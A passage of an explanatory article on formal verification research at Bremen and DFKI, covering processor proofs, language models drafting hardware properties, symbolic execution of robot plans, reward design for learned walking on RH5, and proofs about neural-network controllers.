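The bound depends on how a circuit is built as well as what it computes. When Müller and colleagues applied their method to the arithmetic instructions of Ibex, another open-source RISC-V processor, *w* stayed at 5 and the run time grew only linearly. Verifying these instructions at 128 bits took 30 seconds, compared with 454 for MicroRV32. The researchers caution that other instructions and arithmetic units may not behave as well. Designers can therefore choose structures with known bounds, such as tree-like circuits, in which no gate feeds more than one other.

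A method with a polynomial time bound can still be slow. At 32 bits, the SAT method took about 3,000 times as long on the execute unit as the BDD method of 2024. Part of the difference may come from the software and hardware, since the newer SAT tool is written in Python and the older BDD tool in C++, and they ran on different computers. But an engineer could not have predicted any of this from a bound that ignores constant factors. PFV makes the growth in running time predictable, but to estimate the running time in minutes, somebody still has to run the tool on a small version of the design and extrapolate.

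The proofs also depend on the researchers having interpreted the RISC-V manual correctly when they wrote the references. A proof about a design doesn't cover manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire, or stored bits flipped by radiation.

These proofs are still far from covering commercial processors. Size is one obstacle, and Mahzoon and Drechsler mention Intel chips from 2013 with more than 5 billion transistors. Pipelining is another. MicroRV32 finishes one instruction before it starts the next, but a pipelined processor works on several at once, so one instruction may need a result that another has not yet stored. Checking instructions in isolation can't reveal such a conflict. RISC-V International also lists designs on the market that execute instructions out of order or have several cores.

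Companies already prove parts of such chips correct. Weingarten and colleagues cite a formal verification of the Pentium 4's floating-point divider, published in 2003. PFV also guarantees a limit on the time and memory a proof needs, but so far only for much simpler processors.

### Language models as assistants

Engineers often can't fully prove a large chip correct, so they prove selected properties instead, for example that a counter returns to zero after a reset. Someone has to extract these properties from long documents and write them in a formal language. The Bremen researchers have tried using language models for this work.

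Hassan, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) review such attempts in *Prompt. Verify. Repeat. LLMs in the Hardware Verification Cycle*. In one from 2024, Hassan and others had models write invariants, properties that must always hold, and then altered the design to see whether the invariants caught the changes. In another, a model repaired four of five kinds of bug that researchers had planted in OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. It failed on a wrong constant, perhaps because nothing about a number shows that it is wrong. Qayyum, Ahmadi-Pour and colleagues (2024) had a model write properties for small modules, such as a one-bit adder, as a first step towards proofs about larger ones. Drechsler has used GPT-4o to draft the induction proofs behind PFV's bounds.

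*Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models* (Müller, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest measured result. The pipeline splits the documentation into pieces, has a language model turn each into properties, matches the signal names to the design, and sends syntax errors back to the model for correction. A commercial proof tool then checks the properties. On OpenTitan's timer module, the properties generated with GPT-5 mini covered 67.6% of the design, compared with 36.3% for those from a single prompt to GPT-5 Chat. Of the properties with valid syntax, 49.7% held, compared with 24.1% for the single prompt. The pipeline run took 130 minutes and cost $1.58.

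These percentages make the output as a whole look better than it was. Of the 222 properties GPT-5 mini wrote, a third had invalid syntax, and only about 73 had valid syntax and held. On a second module, a pattern generator, coverage rose only from 31.4% to 38.4%. When a property fails, an engineer must find out whether the design or the property is wrong. Hassan and colleagues also warn that a badly written property may hold on a faulty design.

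By late 2026, AI systems had become far better at mathematical proofs. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The release included a version for the theorem prover Lean, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). About 45% of the papers OpenAI posted at the time came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

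The models in the OpenTitan experiment were much weaker, but that explains only part of the gap. Mathematicians had stated the Unique Games Conjecture long before, and Lean rejects any proof of it that contains a mistake, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the author is. On OpenTitan, the model wrote the properties to be proved, and no prover can check those against the documentation. Stronger models will probably make fewer syntax errors, but people will still have to review the properties.

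Language models are therefore safer for finding proofs than for writing specifications. *Large Lemma Miners*, a 2025 paper on hardware proofs, uses models to suggest lemmas, the intermediate claims from which a tool builds a larger proof. A bad suggestion wastes some computing time, but the tool won't accept a lemma it can't prove. A model could likewise try to repair the SAMS proofs after a code change, and Isabelle would check the result.

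## Verifying robots that plan and learn

The collision guard and the processor proofs do not cover the software that decides what a robot does next. In a household robot, this software may include a plan, a program that describes how to do a task such as setting a table and calls other programs to recognise objects, drive and grasp. Engineers mostly test plans by simulating hand-picked cases, which often miss rare situations, as Meywerk (2023) points out in *Modelling, Verification and Test of High-Level Robotic Plans*, a doctoral thesis that Drechsler supervised.

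Meywerk, Walter and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to prove such plans correct in *Towards Formal Verification of Plans for Cognition-enabled Autonomous Robotic Agents*. Drechsler and Daniel Große reviewed the method the same year in *Ensuring Correctness of Next Generation Devices*, where both give DFKI and the University of Bremen as their affiliations. The German Research Foundation funded the work through EASE, the university's research centre for everyday robot activities.

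### Running a plan in unknown surroundings

The team's tool, SEECER, uses symbolic execution, which treats programs much as symbolic simulation treats circuits. SEECER runs the plan with symbols in place of unknown facts about the robot's surroundings. When the plan reaches a branch where both outcomes are possible, SEECER splits the run in two and records the condition for each path.

On a real robot, every action in the plan would activate cameras and motors. The researchers replace these with a model, a set of rules for what each action changes and what each sensor reports. They also add assertions, which are conditions that must hold at certain points in the plan. At each assertion, a solver searches for surroundings in which the condition would fail. If it finds none on any path, the plan is correct for that model.

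The 2019 example is the Wumpus World, a textbook game in which a robot explores a square grid of rooms, looking for gold. One room contains a monster, the Wumpus, and others may contain pits. The robot notices a stench in the rooms next to the Wumpus and a breeze in those next to a pit. It has one arrow, which flies straight ahead and kills the Wumpus if it hits. The main property to prove is that the robot never enters a room with a pit or a live Wumpus.

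Suppose the robot starts in the south-west corner, facing north, and senses a stench but no breeze. The Wumpus must then be in the room to the north or the room to the east. The plan shoots the arrow and checks for the stench again. If the stench has gone, the Wumpus was to the north and is now dead. If it remains, the Wumpus is to the east, and a correct plan treats the neighbouring rooms as unsafe. In one faulty version, the programmers had left out a "not", so the plan marked the neighbouring rooms as safe exactly when the stench remained. A tester would notice this only if the test happened to put the Wumpus where the error shows, whereas the solver searches for such a place.

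SEECER found the faults in two incorrect plans in less than a second for every grid it tried. Proving the corrected plans safe took longer, because the tool had to explore every path. The simpler plan gives up at the first breeze, and its proof took at most 16 minutes. The other explores the grid column by column, and its proof times grew quickly:

| Grid | No pits | One pit | Five pits |
|---|---|---|---|
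| 4 × 4 | 4 s | 40 s | 1 min |
| 6 × 6 | 26 s | 12 min | 3 h 49 min |
| 8 × 8 | 2 min | 1 h 33 min | over 8 h |
| 10 × 10 | 4 min | 7 h 56 min | over 8 h |

Each proof covers every placement of the gold, the Wumpus and the pits, but only for one grid size and one number of pits. The game also lacks most of the difficulties of household work, since its sensors are never wrong, its actions always have the prescribed effects, and nothing moves except the robot and its arrow. Meywerk and colleagues intended their method for everyday work in human environments, but this example shows only that it works on a small puzzle.

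### From the game to a supermarket shelf

Later experiments came closer to real tasks. In work from 2020 included in Meywerk's thesis, a two-armed robot moves goods from a supermarket shelf to a table. The researchers described the scene in 56 logical sentences, dividing the shelf into twelve positions. They required that every action have its intended effect, that no two objects ever share a position, and that all the goods end up on the table.

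SEECER proved the plan correct for two objects in about 36 minutes, whatever their initial positions. Verifying a longer plan for refilling the shelf took almost nine hours with three objects. The tool also found the faults that the researchers had planted in four plans. But the model assumes twelve fixed positions, which a real shelf doesn't have, so proving that two objects never share a position doesn't rule out a wide box bumping into its neighbour. Meywerk also developed a tool that searches for cases where such a model and a physics simulator give different results, which helps engineers correct the model.

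A third experiment, from 2022, replaces the model of the surroundings with the assumption that any basic action, such as closing the gripper, can fail at any time in any of the ways its programmers have listed. SEECER then searches for failures that the plan doesn't handle and that would stop the robot. It found such failures in all eight general fetch-and-deliver plans it examined. A few occurred only when an action failed while the plan was already recovering from another failure, a combination that simulation would easily miss. Checking the largest plan took under ten minutes.

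This last result is probably the most useful of the three. It can't prove that the robot puts the cup in the right place, but it depends on much weaker assumptions about the world and revealed real gaps in plans that nobody had altered for the experiment.

### VeryHuman and a requirement for walking

Symbolic execution works on plans because a person wrote their branches, but a robot that learns to walk has no such program. The VeryHuman project, which ran from June 2020 to May 2024, aimed to make learned walking verifiable. The Cyber-Physical Systems department worked on the mathematical description, and DFKI's Robotics Innovation Center worked on learning and control. The German research ministry contributed nearly €1.3 million, according to DFKI's opening press release, *Very Human*. The test robot was RH5, a humanoid that is 2 m tall and weighs 62.5 kg.

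The researchers planned to use a symbolic description of walking to supply the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The description would also give them an abstraction, a simplified model of the robot's behaviour about which they could prove properties.

The project page, DFKI's *VeryHuman*, mentions the centre of pressure as a possible criterion for stability. This is the point under the foot where the ground's upward force effectively acts. If it reaches the edge of the foot, the foot can start to tip. Suppose the robot stands on one foot, 20 cm long and 10 cm wide, and should keep the centre of pressure at least 1 cm from every edge. With *x* and *y* measured in centimetres from the middle of the foot, the logical condition is:

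for every time *t*, |*x*(*t*)| ≤ 9 and |*y*(*t*)| ≤ 4.

As a reward, the same requirement becomes:

*r*(*t*) = 1 if |*x*(*t*)| ≤ 9 and |*y*(*t*)| ≤ 4, and *r*(*t*) = −1 otherwise.

A single violation makes the condition false but lowers the reward only slightly, for example from 1,000 to 998 over a thousand time steps. Under both versions, a robot that stands still meets the requirement perfectly. DFKI's researchers raised this problem themselves, asking whether such criteria really specify walking.

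### A reward from the phases of a step

Harnack, Lüth and colleagues (2023) describe a reward that uses the order of leg movements in *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking*. They tested it on a simulated compass walker, which has two stiff legs joined at the hip, like a pair of compasses. Because it has no knees, the swinging leg would scrape the ground, but the simulation ignores this.

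Two angles and their rates of change describe the walker's state. Each of the four numbers is either positive or not, which gives 16 combinations. Ideal walking needs only four of them. In all four, the hip moves forward over the stance foot, the one on the ground:

| Phase | Stance foot | Swinging foot | Swinging leg moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ahead of the hip | Behind the hip | Forward |
| 2 | Ahead of the hip | Ahead of the hip | Forward |
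| 3 | Behind the hip | Ahead of the hip | Forward |
| 4 | Behind the hip | Ahead of the hip | Back |

When the swinging foot lands, the legs exchange roles and phase 1 begins again. The researchers wrote this cycle as a hybrid automaton, a model that combines a few distinct phases with equations for the continuous movement within each. At each time step, the walker receives +1 for staying in the cycle or entering it, and −1 for leaving it or going through it in the wrong order.

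Errors can occur even in this short translation from description to reward. The formula printed in the paper gives +1 only for moving to the next phase or entering the cycle from outside, so, read literally, it penalizes the walker for every time step it spends within a phase. The caption of the accompanying figure gives the intended rule.

The researchers trained controllers with four combinations of rewards, 15 times each. All four rewarded distance and penalised falls and jerky control. With the phase reward or a common reward for moving forward, training came close to its best result after about 200,000 steps, sooner than with neither. The two together gave the longest walks. Results varied least between runs with the phase reward alone, where the standard deviation of the distance was 0.74 m, compared with 1.19 m for the forward reward. So the symbolic description helped the walker learn,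 at least on this very simple machine.

### Why a high reward is not a proof

The weights in Harnack and colleagues' reward show how training can trade a requirement against other goals. In the version without the forward reward, the phase reward has a weight of 0.01, so a time step outside the cycle lowers the total reward by 0.02. The walker also gets 1 point for every metre it has covered after ten seconds. If a controller spends 50 time steps outside the cycle but gets more than a metre further as a result, it therefore scores higher than one that never leaves the cycle.

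A larger weight would discourage such trades, but training would still sample only some of the walker's possible movements. All the experiments began from the same position and speed, so even a controller with a perfect score in every run might leave the cycle after a slightly different start or a push.

A proof would have to cover all of these cases. One would insert the trained network into the automaton's equations and show that, from every starting state in a given range, the walker goes through the phases in the right order. Harnack and colleagues provide the reward and a model suitable for proofs, but leave the proof about the trained controller to future work. They suggest using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous movement with sudden changes.

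DFKI's announcement at the end of the project, *Synergizing sub-symbolic and symbolic AI*, makes much stronger claims. It says the method rewards results that "are mathematically verifiable" and allows the robot to verify its own decisions mathematically. The paper on rewards demonstrates neither. The project's publication list does include a 2022 paper by Lukas Groß, Lüth and others on the region of attraction of a pendulum controller, meaning the starting states from which the controller brings the pendulum to its target. That paper deals with guarantees, but only for a single pendulum and a controller computed from equations.

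### How RH5 walked at 0.43 m/s

The same press release reports that RH5 walked at up to 0.43 m/s. A reader could easily take this for a success of the new learning method, but the controller was not a learned one. Bergonzani, Popescu and colleagues (2023) computed the walk from models of the robot, as they explain in *Fast Dynamic Walking with RH5 Humanoid Robot*:

1. A person sets the speed and direction with a joystick. A planner chooses the next footsteps and a path for the zero-moment point, which on flat ground coincides with the centre of pressure. It places the fixed points of this path inside the area that the feet support.
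2. A second program treats the robot as a pendulum balanced on its foot. It solves an optimal-control problem to find a movement of the centre of mass that follows the planned path without much acceleration.
3. A thousand times a second, a third program computes joint movements that follow the plan as closely as possible, within limits on torque, joint acceleration and friction. Force sensors in the ankles help to soften impacts.

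RH5, without its head and arms, walked about 2 m, as far as its safety crane allowed. Cameras measured a speed of 0.433 m/s. Bergonzani and colleagues report this as the first time RH5 reached that speed, and they list two faster humanoids, Munich's Lola at 0.92 m/s and South Korea's DRC-Hubo+ at 0.44 m/s. DFKI, however, says that to the researchers' knowledge no humanoid had dynamically walked this fast before.

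Bergonzani and colleagues report measurements but do not prove any property of the walk. The planner and the limits build some requirements into the computed movement, including that the feet must not slip. But these requirements apply only to the model, and at higher speeds the real feet slid and the robot turned away from its original direction. Feet also touched the ground too early, which the researchers attribute to differences between the robot and its model. A theorem about the computed movement would also have applied only to the model.

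### Proving a property of a system with a neural network

Proofs about learned controllers exist for simpler machines. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) split the problem in two. A specialised solver proves that the network meets a condition on its inputs and outputs. A theorem prover then proves that the whole system is safe with any controller that meets this condition, so nobody has to understand the network's internal numbers.

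One example is a car that a neural network keeps on a straight road in a crosswind. The car's position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 units, and the wind can change by up to 1 unit per time step. The network receives the current reading *s*₁ and the previous reading *s*₀, and returns a change in sideways velocity, *c*. It must meet this condition:

if |*s*₀| ≤ 3.25 and |*s*₁| ≤ 3.25, then |*c* + 2*s*₁ − *s*₀| < 1.25.

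In other words, the network's output must stay within 1.25 of *s*₀ − 2*s*₁. With exactly that output, the old position and velocity cancel out of the equation for the car's next position, leaving only the change in the wind and the sensor errors. The current error counts twice and the previous one once. Together with the network's own deviation, the next position is therefore less than

1.25 + 1 + 2(0.25) + 0.25 = 3

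units from the middle of the road. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so the condition applies again at the following step. As with insertion sort, induction extends the argument without limit, provided that the car starts suitably. Fully automatic tools usually calculate which states a system can reach, and their guarantees normally cover only a limited period.

To train the network, the researchers' software, Vehicle, turns the condition into a loss function, a number that training is meant to reduce, much as a reward is a number that training is meant to increase. After training, Vehicle uses the solver to check whether the network meets the condition for every permitted input. VeryHuman's published work on walking includes no such check.

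Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof for the car in four theorem provers, including Isabelle. In another, Rocq, they also used equations for continuous change to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. Like the SAMS proofs, these proofs depend on models of the physical world. The model for the car is a few lines long, and the car's network has two inputs.

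RH5 has 32 degrees of freedom, and its feet strike the ground at every step. To prove that it stays upright, researchers would have to find a condition on its controller that is strong enough to guarantee this and simple enough for a solver to check. The proof would also need a limit on how far the robot can depart from its model, like the limits on wind and sensor error for the car. The early landings and sliding feet suggest that this limit would be hard to establish.
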